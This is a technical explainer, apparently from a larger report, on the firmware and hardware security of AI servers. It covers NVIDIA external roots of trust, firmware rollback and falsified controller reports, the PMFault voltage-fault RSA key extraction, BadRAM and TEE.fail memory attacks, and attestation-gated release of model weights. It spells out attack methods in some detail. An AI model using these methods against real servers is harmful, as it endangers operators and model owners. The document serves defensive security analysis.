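NVIDIA places separate security chips, called external roots of trust (ERoTs), beside components that boot from flash memory. An ERoT checks the signature on a component's firmware before the component runs it. The HMC's software doesn't perform this check, so an intruder on the HMC can't turn it off by changing that software.

The most detailed public account of ERoTs is in NVIDIA's manual for a different product, an NVLink switch tray that connects GPUs across a rack. The manual lists ERoTs for the tray's BMC, its processor, its FPGA and each of its two NVSwitches. The public guides for the HGX board give less detail. The DGX B200 guide lists one ERoT version for the whole GPU tray and doesn't name the components it covers. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* refers readers to a specification of the Hopper board's management architecture on NVOnline,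 NVIDIA's partner portal.

| Component | Root of trust in the public documents |
|---|---|
| Server's BMC | A separate ERoT on the DGX B200 and on the switch tray |
| Host's boot firmware | A separate ERoT on the DGX B200; the switch tray's processor has one too |
| HMC | Probably a separate ERoT, since NVIDIA's update steps mention one named HGX_ERoT_BMC_0 |
| NVSwitches and FPGA | Separate ERoTs on the switch tray; not itemised for the DGX B200 |
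| GPU | An ERoT for the H100, plus a root of trust inside the GPU |
| Power supplies, PCIe switches and drives | No ERoT in the DGX B200 guide's version table |

The last row doesn't mean that those parts accept any firmware, because their makers may build in checks of their own.

The GPU's internal root of trust is also the basis for the attestation that some model owners require before they release weights to a server. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its update guides how the GPU and its ERoT divide the work of checking the VBIOS.

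Dell's Chinese-language support article *PowerEdge XE8640 GPU ERoT 更新失败* reports that updating the H100's ERoT chip from the host's operating system fails if Secure Boot is on, because Linux then blocks the direct hardware access that the installer needs. Dell's solution is to turn Secure Boot off, install the update and turn Secure Boot on again. While Secure Boot is off, the host would start an unsigned bootloader, and a disk key sealed to PCR 7 would stay locked.

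### What an intruder on the HMC could try

An intruder with administrator access to the HMC could try to take control of the GPUs, starting by sending one an altered VBIOS. The GPU's root of trust or its ERoT should reject the image, because the intruder doesn't have NVIDIA's signing key. The same applies to altered firmware for an NVSwitch or any other component with an ERoT. If the HMC has its own ERoT, as the name in NVIDIA's guide suggests, it should also reject altered HMC firmware at the next start. The intruder might still leave something in the HMC's stored configuration, as Moore did on another maker's controller.

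No published test confirms that these rejections happen on an HGX board. Supermicro's controllers also had signed firmware and a root of trust, but Binarly still ran an altered kernel on one. NVIDIA keeps its detailed specification in a partner portal, so outsiders can't easily tell which bytes each signature covers.

#### An older signed version

The intruder could then try rolling back to genuine firmware with a known flaw. To prevent this, the ERoT on NVIDIA's switch tray stores the lowest security version that anyone can install, and it can permanently stop accepting particular signing keys. In the manual's example, the chip has revoked 57 of its 64 key slots and still accepts the other seven.

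The security version is separate from the ordinary version number. For example, releases 1.4 and 1.5 might both have security version 1, while release 1.6 has security version 2 because it fixes a serious flaw. The chip accepts all three releases while the stored minimum is 1, but refuses the two older ones once the minimum is 2. Installing 1.6 therefore doesn't prevent a return to an older release unless the update also raises the minimum. The switch tray has a separate command for raising it.

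Ordinary version checks give little protection, because NVIDIA lets administrators override them. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, and the update tool for the DGX B200 has an option to force an update. One update command on the switch tray ignores version checks, although NVIDIA tells owners to use it only for the host's boot firmware and only as a last resort. Administrators need to downgrade when a new release causes problems, but an intruder with their privileges can also downgrade the firmware.

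The public entry on CVE-2024-0114 doesn't show whether version 1.6.0 for the Hopper boards raised the minimum firmware version the HMC will accept. If it didn't, a BMC administrator might be able to force the HMC back to 1.5.0 and exploit the flaw that 1.6.0 fixed. An owner should ask NVIDIA or the server maker before treating the update as permanent.

NVIDIA's machines keep a second copy of some firmware in flash, which could give an intruder another way to restore an old version. According to NVIDIA, the ERoT on a Grace system falls back to the second copy if the first is corrupt. The second copy may still be the old version after an update, so NVIDIA's instructions include a step that copies the new firmware over it. If staff skip that step, an intruder who damages the first copy could bring the old version back, unless it is below the ERoT's minimum version.

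#### A false report

Finally, the intruder could leave the firmware alone and falsify what the HMC reports. The HMC could report that a GPU runs the latest firmware when it doesn't, or that an overheating GPU is healthy. If the BMC copies this data into its own Redfish pages, staff who log in to an uncompromised BMC would still see the false values.

The defence for firmware is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that components use to identify themselves and report measurements. On the switch tray, a caller can send an ERoT a nonce and request its measurements. The ERoT signs both the measurements and the nonce, and the caller can retrieve its certificates separately to check the signature. The BMC relays the request and the answer, but if it were compromised, the verifier would notice if it altered the measurements or replayed an old answer.

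A compromised BMC can still block the request, so a verifier has to treat a missing report as a failure. It might also forward the request to a clean board in another server and return that board's genuine report. The verifier can catch this only if it has a record of which certificate belongs to which server. These checks don't protect staff who read the version number on the BMC's web page and never verify a signature.

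Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the GPU. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation fails. Staff who know this could dismiss a real mismatch as another repaired memory channel. They should confirm that the particular GPU was repaired before accepting the mismatch.

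SPDM measurements cover firmware and configuration, so they wouldn't expose a false temperature reading or a concealed hardware fault. NVIDIA's driver on the host reads many of the same values directly from the GPU. Comparing the two sets could reveal that the HMC is reporting false values, unless the intruder also controls the host.

An intruder who only wants to do damage may not need to defeat any of these checks. NVIDIA warns in the DGX B200 guide that a heavy workload during a firmware update can leave a component unusable. Someone who can start updates could try to cause this deliberately by starting one during a training run.

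### BlueField-3's own controller

A DGX B200 contains at least one more management controller, the BMC on its BlueField-3 network card. BlueField-3 is a network processor with its own cores, memory and operating system, and it can handle networking and storage work for the host. The card also has a separate root-of-trust chip. According to NVIDIA's documentation, administrators query the firmware versions of the BMC and the root-of-trust chip separately, both through the card's BMC.

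The card's BMC has its own network address and login. Moore's 2026 survey includes BlueField-3 controllers alongside ordinary server BMCs. Isolating the server's BMC and turning off IPMI on it does not protect the card's BMC. Model weights may pass through the card on their way to or from the server, and an intruder who got from the card's BMC to its main processor might be able to copy any that weren't encrypted.

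NVIDIA has patched these cards repeatedly. It published a security bulletin in January 2024 for the BMCs on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reports that a later BlueField flaw, CVE-2025-23256, could let attackers manipulate data, though no attacks were known at the time. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists a further round of updates from 28 July 2026. Owners who track firmware by server model can easily miss these updates, because NVIDIA publishes them under the name of the network card.

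## Correct firmware on altered hardware: the PMFault and BadRAM experiments

Firmware checks verify code, but they depend on the processor executing that code correctly and on memory returning what the processor stored there. The wrong supply voltage can make the processor execute code incorrectly, and a memory module that reports the wrong size can make memory return the wrong data. The management controller's I2C links can reach both the voltage regulator and the chip that stores the module's size.

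### Lowering the processor's voltage from the controller

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, changed the voltage of a running server through its management controller. Their main test board was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED AST2400 controller. The board is an ordinary, older server model without GPUs.

A processor normally requests its voltage from the regulator over a private link. Regulators in servers often also connect to the Power Management Bus (PMBus), a form of I2C. A command on PMBus can override the processor's request. On the X11SSL-CF, Supermicro's default jumper settings joined PMBus to the general management bus, where the controller could use it. Supermicro's manual did not mention these jumpers.

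Chen and Oswald found three ways to send commands to the regulator. Someone with a login to the controller could install altered firmware on it, because this board's update function didn't verify a signature. Someone with full privileges on the host could do the same through the KCS channel, without a controller login. The third way required no change to any firmware, because an ordinary IPMI command passes messages to any I2C device connected to the controller, including the regulator. This command also needs no password over KCS.

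The host's processor could also reach the regulator directly, but it couldn't carry out the attack that way. It halted as soon as the regulator switched to the new setting, so it couldn't send the command to switch back. The management controller keeps running while the host is halted, so it can lower the voltage and then restore it.

Chen and Oswald attacked enclaves because an intruder with full privileges on the host can already read ordinary programs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run part of its code in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system isn't supposed to be able to read. Earlier attacks, including Plundervolt, caused errors in enclaves by lowering the voltage through a register in the processor. Intel disabled that register with an update, and SGX attestation shows whether a machine has it disabled. PMFault doesn't use the register, so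 the update doesn't stop it.

At a lower voltage, circuits switch more slowly, and some results are not ready when the processor needs them. With the processor running at 2 GHz, multiplications started to give wrong results at 0.845 volts.

### How one wrong signature reveals a private key

Chen and Oswald then had an enclave sign data with an RSA key while the controller gradually lowered the voltage. An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds p or q can compute the private key.

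To save time, most software computes a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combines them. Suppose an error affects only the half for q. The faulty signature s' of a message m is then still correct modulo p, which means that p divides s'^e − m and q does not. The attacker therefore computes

p = gcd(s'^e − m, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which is easy to compute even for very large numbers.

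As a toy example, take p = 7 and q = 11, so that N = 77, with e = 7 and the message 5. The correct signature is 26, and raising 26 to the 7th power modulo 77 gives 5. Suppose an error in the half of the computation done modulo 11 changes the signature to 61. Raising 61 to the 7th power modulo 77 gives 19. The difference between 19 and 5 is 14, and the greatest common divisor of 14 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

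Chen and Oswald ran 253 automated tests in 545 minutes. Of these, 194 produced a faulty signature, and 66 of those signatures revealed the private key, about one every eight minutes. The other 128 faulty signatures did not, presumably because the error did not affect exactly one half of the signature computation. The tests ran from a controller with modified firmware, but the host's boot firmware was genuine, so the host's secure boot and PCRs would have had nothing to detect.

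SGX attestation wouldn't have revealed the attack either. It covers neither the controller's firmware nor the board's jumpers, and it can't show whether another chip controls the regulator. Software can partly defend against the attack by verifying each signature before releasing it. In the toy example, this check would yield 19 instead of 5, so the enclave would discard the signature. Chen and Oswald recommend such countermeasures in the short term but don't expect them to remove the problem. In the long term, they want the processor to monitor its own supply voltage or to contain the regulator.

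### Destroying the processor, and the boards that resisted

The regulator also accepted settings far above the processor's limit. The Xeon's specified maximum is 1.52 volts, but Chen and Oswald raised the voltage to about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond. Doing this twice permanently disabled the processor. They got the same result with a second, identical processor and stopped there for environmental and financial reasons.

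The missing check here is a voltage limit built into the regulator's hardware. A limit that software can change would not stop an intruder on the bus, who could change it first. This regulator also offers a passcode to block unwanted commands, but the passcode has only 16 bits, so an intruder could try all 65,536 possible values.

| Board | What Chen and Oswald achieved | Why no more |
|---|---|---|
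| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | Key theft from an enclave and two destroyed processors | |
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | A crash, by lowering the voltage with IPMI commands | A third party had lent the machines, which ruled out destructive tests |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Switching the regulator off, which somebody had to undo by cutting the power on site | They had no documentation for setting this regulator's voltage |
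| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | Nothing | The board already had protections |

Supermicro acknowledged the problem in 2022 and said it was looking into fixes for the X11 generation. Intel didn't find its own server boards vulnerable and didn't comment on what the attack meant for SGX.

Supermicro had designed three protections into the X12 board before it heard of PMFault. The controller accepted only signed firmware, it filtered out IPMI commands aimed at the regulator, and the board no longer connected the regulator to the host's processor. The signature check is weaker than it looked in 2023, since Binarly later bypassed it on several Supermicro boards. The filter is part of the controller's own software, so an intruder who takes over the controller's operating system could skip it and, if the controller is still wired to the regulator, might send the commands directly. Chen and Oswald did not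 test this, but they warned that the controller's software might have other flaws.

### A memory module that reports the wrong size

Each memory module has a chip that stores serial presence detect (SPD) data, including the module's size and speed. The boot firmware reads this data to set up memory. heise online's *BadRAM* points out that many servers accept the SPD data without verifying it, although it is unsigned.

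De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, altered this chip so that a module appeared larger than it was. As a simplified example, suppose the chip reports 32 gigabytes for a 16-gigabyte module. The processor then uses one more address bit, which the module ignores, so the addresses 5 and 21 gigabytes from the start reach the same memory cell. The second address is called an alias of the first.

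BadRAM targets AMD's SEV-SNP, a form of confidential computing that protects a whole virtual machine from the cloud provider that runs it. SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the host from writing to it, but the processor enforces the write restriction by address. If the virtual machine owns the memory at 5 gigabytes, the processor blocks the host from writing to that address. But the processor treats the alias at 21 gigabytes, a second address for the same memory, as ordinary host memory, so the host can change the virtual machine's data by writing there.

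The host doesn't have the encryption key, so it can't choose what its changes will decrypt to. It can, however, copy the encrypted bytes and put them back later. Whether the processor notices depends on the type of memory encryption, as De Meulemeester and colleagues compare them:

| Technology | Hides the data | Detects altered data | Detects old data put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Intel SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
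| Newer, "scalable" Intel SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The original SGX had the strongest encryption but could protect only a limited amount of memory. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, explains that the makers gave up some of these guarantees to protect much more memory, and relied on access restrictions instead. BadRAM defeats those restrictions on SEV-SNP.

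The researchers used it to forge attestation reports. Putting old data back could work roughly as follows. The attacker starts a genuine virtual machine and records the encrypted bytes that hold its measurement, then starts an altered one and writes the recorded bytes over its measurement. The processor decrypts them without detecting the substitution and signs a report that describes the genuine virtual machine. The signature is valid and AMD's key has not leaked, but the customer is connected to a machine that the attacker modified.

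### Cost, conditions and AMD's fix

The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the memory module only once, then worked in software on the host. According to heise online, some manufacturers don't write-protect the chip at all, and where they do, a Raspberry Pi can remove the protection.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (December 2024) lists two alternatives to physical access for an attacker: kernel-level privileges on a server whose memory module doesn't comply with the standard, or control of the root of trust for boot firmware updates. The flaw, CVE-2024-21944, affects third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. AMD rates it 5.3 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The rating doesn't account for secrets that a customer may send the attacker after believing a forged report.

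AMD fixed the flaw by checking for memory aliases at startup. The fix requires updates to both the boot firmware and the SEV firmware, so an owner who installs only one remains exposed. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed the updates work. Intel's scalable SGX and TDX already had a similar check.

The updated firmware also sets a flag in each attestation report once it has checked for aliases and found none. The flag returns to zero at every restart. Customers should have their verifier reject any report where the flag isn't set, because a provider could otherwise run the old firmware and still pass.

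A check at startup can't rule out aliases created later, as De Meulemeester and colleagues themselves pointed out. AMD has since said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it won't fix another attack by the same team, because the attack needs physical access to the motherboard and SEV-SNP isn't meant to resist attackers who have it.

### Whether a controller could do this without physical access

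Many controllers can at least reach the SPD chips through the general I2C command that Moore found at most vendors. Moore also lists a command on HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5 that permanently changes the identity data of memory modules, and the firmware registers it as requiring only the lowest ordinary account level. He doesn't say whether this changes the SPD chip or a separate record, and none of his published tests creates an alias.

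In August 2026, *Download More RAM*, by Collins, Chothia and colleagues, showed that software alone can make the alteration. The attack starts from a privileged account on a Windows PC, rewrites the SPD chip and restarts the machine. The PC then appears to have twice its real memory, and the attacker can use the aliases to read and change memory that Windows protects even from administrators.

The attack worked only on modules without write protection. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) says Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one unprotected product line. Modules from Crucial and Kingston had partial protection, which blocked this software attack even though a Raspberry Pi wired to the module can bypass it. The survey covered consumer memory, so it doesn't show how many server modules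 are unprotected.

A compromised controller could therefore plausibly prepare a BadRAM attack on some servers, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this. The board would have to let the controller write to the SPD chips, and the modules would have to lack write protection. Some boards have a firmware setting that blocks such writes, but it wouldn't stop the controller if it applies only to the host's connection. The controller can restart the host so that the boot firmware reads the altered data. On an EPYC server with AMD's update, the startup check should then find the aliases. Without the update, the intruder would still need their own code on the host, or direct access to its memory, to use them.

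The BadRAM researchers told heise online that changed boot firmware could create aliases without any alteration to the memory module. A controller that can write to the host's flash might therefore be able to create them this way. Because this attack uses altered code, AMD Platform Secure Boot should block it if the server's maker enabled that feature.

### What such faults could do to training and inference

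Neither experiment involved a GPU or an AI model. In an AI server, the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic and have their own voltage regulators, which Chen and Oswald did not test. The host's processor prepares the data, sends work to the GPUs and saves checkpoints, the copies of the weights used to resume training after a failure.

A crash is the easiest result to cause. If one server fails during a training run across thousands of GPUs, the others usually have to stop and go back to the last checkpoint. An intruder who repeated this could waste a lot of expensive computing time, and destroying a processor would take its server out of use until somebody replaced the chip. Slowing one server down can also slow the whole run, because the other machines wait for it at each step. The power-limit commands in Moore's catalogue could do this, and six vendors register them for ordinary low-level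 accounts.

Errors that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. Engineers call them silent data corruption, and accidental cases are well documented. Meta reported in 2024 that silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, not counting any errors it didn't notice.

In training, one wrong number may disappear when the system averages it with the results from many other GPUs, or it may be large enough to ruin the run. An error in a saved checkpoint affects everything that starts from it. During inference, an error in the stored weights can affect every answer until somebody reloads the model. Operators can catch some of these errors by comparing the hash of a checkpoint with one taken before it was saved, or by repeating a calculation on another server.

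There appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately corrupting a model through a management controller in this way. It would also be much harder than stealing an RSA key. PMFault could use almost any error in one half of the signature, and Chen and Oswald could try again about every two minutes. To make a model give a particular wrong answer, an attacker has to change specific numbers in a specific way, but a drop in voltage disturbs whatever the processor is doing at the time. BadRAM lets an attacker choose which memory to change, but if SEV-SNP encrypts that memory, the attacker can only restore old data or write bytes that decrypt to nonsense.

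Stealing the weights could be more practical, because the attacker doesn't need to change the model. If the model's owner releases the decryption key to any virtual machine with a valid SEV-SNP report, a forged report is enough to obtain the key. Requiring a report from the GPU as well adds a second check that BadRAM did not break.

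## Model weights released only after attestation: confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

A model's owner can run it on a server while treating the server's operator, host software and management controller as hostile. The server stores only encrypted weights, and the owner keeps the key. A key server releases the key only after the processor and the GPUs have signed reports of what they are running, and it encrypts the key so that only a protected part of the machine can read it. NVIDIA first built GPU support for this into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

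NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. In the threat model they describe, the attacker controls the host's boot firmware and operating system and can tamper with the links to the GPU, flash its firmware, and use the BMC to change the GPU's settings. The design is meant to keep the weights secret and unaltered against this attacker, but not to keep the server running.

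### Where the weights lie unencrypted

On an ordinary server, disk encryption protects the weights only while they are on disk. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that after the host loads the weights, they are in plaintext in its memory and on the links to the GPUs. GPU memory is exposed too, because host administrators can normally read and change it through an address window on the PCIe bus. An intruder who gets from the controller to the host's kernel can therefore copy the weights from whichever location is easiest.

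| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Hopper, confidential mode | Blackwell, confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Plaintext unless the owner encrypts it | Encrypted by the owner | Encrypted by the owner |
| Host memory | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext, open to the host | Plaintext behind a hardware firewall | Behind a hardware firewall |
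| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Plaintext | Encrypted |

A GPU can compute only on plaintext, so the weights must be readable inside it even in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid say the weights are also encrypted in Blackwell's GPU memory, but the encrypted paths they list and measure all carry data to a GPU or between GPUs.

### The protected virtual machine and its link to the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the host's processor. AMD provides this protection through SEV-SNP, which BadRAM attacked, and Intel through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory exists only while that machine runs. The hypervisor, the host software that starts and stops virtual machines, never has the key.

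Ordinary devices can't read the protected memory directly, and neither could an H100 in Gu and colleagues' tests. The weights therefore travel in stages:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the protected virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with a small processor in the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret and derive the session keys from it.
2. The virtual machine encrypts a block of weights and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host and its devices can read.
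3. The GPU copies the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

An H100 uses 44 session keys, 32 of them for the engines that copy data. Each channel keeps a counter that goes up with every transfer, so the GPU's check fails if the host puts an old block back into the buffer.

The firewall keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all four million or so addresses in the 16-megabyte register window. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, most of the rest returned errors, and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the ones that are still readable are harmless.

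The study also found smaller leaks. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of their metadata readable, so a hostile host can see when calls happen and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. How long larger transfers take also reveals something about their size. None of these leaks exposes the weights, but the team could not assess the path that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, uses for its own transfers, because that code is closed-source.

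### The GPU's identity key

The GPU proves its identity much as a DICE device does. In the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

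Altered firmware should not get that far. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA engineer's account of the boot order, in which the external root of trust starts first on boards that have one, followed by a security processor inside the GPU. Both the external chip and the GPU's permanent boot code check that processor's firmware. An intruder who used the HMC flaws to submit an altered image would have to get it past both checks.

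### Releasing the key, step by step

Suppose a company wants to run its model on eight GPUs in somebody else's data centre.

1. The company encrypts the weights, signs the encrypted package and sends it to the server. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes such a package as inert until it reaches an attested environment, so the operator can store and copy it freely.
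2. The operator starts the protected virtual machine. The processor measures the machine's initial memory, which contains the software that will handle the weights.
3. The virtual machine asks the company's key server for the decryption key. The key server replies with a fresh nonce.
4. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and keeps the private half in its protected memory. It requests a signed report from the processor, which includes the nonce and a hash of the public key.
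5. It also requests a signed report from each GPU, with a nonce. An H100's report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings.
6. The verifier follows the certificates behind each report up to AMD or Intel, and to NVIDIA. It starts from its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
7. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The host can block this request, so the verifier should treat silence as a failure.
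8. It compares the measurements with reference values. For the GPU, these come in signed files that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and the VBIOS.
9. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the private half from step 4 can recover it.

The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over the SPDM sessions. The controller may carry or record any of these messages without obtaining the key.

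Without the hash in step 4, the host could pass on a genuine report alongside its own public key, and the key server would encrypt the weight key for the host. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the same link between report and encryption key in a service the company sells.

The GPU reports must also be tied to the virtual machine that presents them. In NVIDIA's design, the program that checks the GPU can run inside the virtual machine and communicate with the GPU through the driver. This program is trusted because the processor's report covers its code. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines processor and GPU attestation in one system. In a test with an H200, it didn't slow inference any more than the protected virtual machine already did, because it does no work after attestation. But in any such arrangement, the GPU's report is only as trustworthy as the processor's, because an attacker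 who can forge the processor's report can replace the program that checks the GPU.

### Four things a hostile controller could try

**Cutting the power** stops the virtual machine and makes the model unavailable to its owner. The encrypted package remains on the disk, but the weight key was only in protected memory. When the GPU resets, it deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. After the restart, the virtual machine has to request the key again and pass the same checks. Cohere warns customers in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the service.

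A compromised controller could turn off the host's Secure Boot, as NVIDIA's team did, and start any operating system. This too should affect only availability, for instance if the new system doesn't run the virtual machine. The processor's attestation report covers the virtual machine and the processor's own firmware, so the company doesn't have to trust the host's operating system or check PCR 7. Altered boot firmware is a partial exception, because it sets up the memory and might create aliases like BadRAM's. On AMD servers, the verifier should therefore require the flag that shows the alias check has run.

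Whether attestation catches older signed firmware depends on the verifier's policy. An old VBIOS with a known flaw still has NVIDIA's signature, and NVIDIA's tool looks up the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so a match shows that the firmware is genuine but not that it is recent. Unless NVIDIA has revoked the old version, the company releasing the weights has to set its own minimum firmware version.

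AMD builds the version number into the processor's attestation key. Each chip has a secret root seed, and for each layer of firmware the processor derives a seed for security version v by hashing repeatedly:

seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root

A processor on version 29 derives its seed by hashing 226 times, and one on version 28 hashes 227 times. Hashing the version 29 seed once more therefore gives the version 28 seed, but getting the version 29 seed from the version 28 seed would require reversing the hash. An intruder who loads version 28 and steals its seed can't sign as version 29, but this protects only an owner who refuses version 28. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists 29 as the lowest acceptable value for one flaw in third-generation EPYC processors.

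These minimum versions have to keep rising. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another set of flaws in its secure processor, the small core that signs these reports. One, a missing lock, could let a host administrator run code on that core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check that could let an administrator redirect some memory traffic on newer EPYC chips and undermine a virtual machine's integrity.

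A management controller that can read host memory would find only ciphertext in the virtual machine's memory and the staging buffers. As long as the memory protection works, this is true whatever the verifier's policy. The ciphertext still reveals a little, because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. Someone who reads it repeatedly can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. Hypervisors have extracted secrets this way, but nobody appears to have tried it from a management controller. AMD's newest EPYC chips can hide the ciphertext from the host.

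### When older firmware gave up the root seed

On third-generation AMD EPYC processors (Milan), loading old firmware can defeat even a strict verifier. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC 7413 chips. They wrote the older firmware to the host's flash through the board's management controller.

Shen and Qin ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw in how the processor's permanent boot code decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned the flaw in 2021 without giving details. AMD had prevented code running there from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them, and the researchers worked out the seed by changing fuses. AMD had designed error checks for these fuses that might have exposed the changes, but they were switched off.

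An attacker who has the root seed can compute the seed for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. They can then sign a report that shows fully updated firmware, so requiring a minimum version doesn't help. Shen and Qin reported the first flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a bulletin on the first in May.

They suggest that future chips block writes to these fuses and derive keys from the firmware's actual content, as DICE does. The second change would prevent AMD from releasing several firmware builds under one security version. For servers already in use, a cautious owner of the weights could refuse to release them to any Milan processor.

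This is the most serious result here for a compromised controller. Many controllers can write to the host's flash, and the standard SEV-SNP threat model assumes the attacker can do so.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Two attacks published in October 2025 require an attacker to open the server and insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
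|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, used in current servers |
| What the interposer does | Redirects some addresses | Lets the attacker record memory traffic |
| Result on Intel | Read memory protected by SGX | Extracted a key that certifies SGX and TDX reports |
| Result on AMD | Broke SEV-SNP attestation | Extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

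Like BadRAM, Battering RAM creates aliases, but only after the server has started. The interposer behaves normally during the startup check and begins creating aliases when the attacker flips a switch, according to its designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The updates against BadRAM therefore don't stop it. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs only brief physical access to the machine, and that the researchers considered rogue cloud staff, police, and people who handle memory modules before delivery as possible attackers.

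*TEE.fail* describes a passive attack that observes memory traffic without altering it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. They also needed control of the host's kernel to route the data they wanted through the one memory channel they could monitor.

The attack exploits the same repeating encryption. Some signing software looks up entries in a table, and which entries it needs depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then observed which ones appeared during a signature and worked out the key from that. One signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

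Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single Intel-signed enclave, so its key let them forge reports for either technology. With a forged TDX report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted the result while running with no protection. A key server that relied on the same evidence would give the attacker the key to the model weights.

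The attacker can do this because the program that should tie the GPU to the virtual machine is no longer genuine. Checking both reports more carefully would not help, since both signatures are valid.

### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attack doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. According to Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, NVIDIA also excludes physical taps on the links between GPUs. However, AMD released updates against another physical attack in December 2025, even though it considers that attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the updates.

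No update is available for these two attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption through microcode, the processor's updatable code. The original SGX resisted such attacks by encrypting the same data differently at every write, but Intel gave this up to raise the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic.

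The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries about remote intruders, including those on a management controller. It is less useful to an owner who wants protection from the operator, because the operator can open the server. Moore complains in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that buyers of confidential computing in the cloud struggle to know what they are getting.

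### Why a stolen identity key is worse than a stolen secret

Someone who steals a chip's attestation key can request the key to any model whose owner accepts that chip, including later models, whereas a stolen key to one set of weights unlocks only that model. The thief doesn't need the original server, because they can sign reports on any computer and describe any software in them, and the owners would see only successful attestations.

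An attacker can also use a chip from outside the victim's data centre. Many verifiers accept any genuine, up-to-date processor, so the attacker can buy one, extract its attestation key at home and use that. The maker can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after it learns which chip is affected.

Owners can close this route by accepting only particular chips. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of processors known to be in secure places, and say that several operators are already introducing such lists or checks of a machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying an attestation to a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that runs a machine endorses it, as does the chip's maker. An attacker would then need the key of a listed chip, and extracting it with TEE.fail requires getting into the building where the chip is kept. But on a Milan server, where an attack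 using only software can expose the seed, a listed chip could be compromised remotely.

These measures bring back some trust in the operator, because somebody has to vouch for where each machine is and who can open it.

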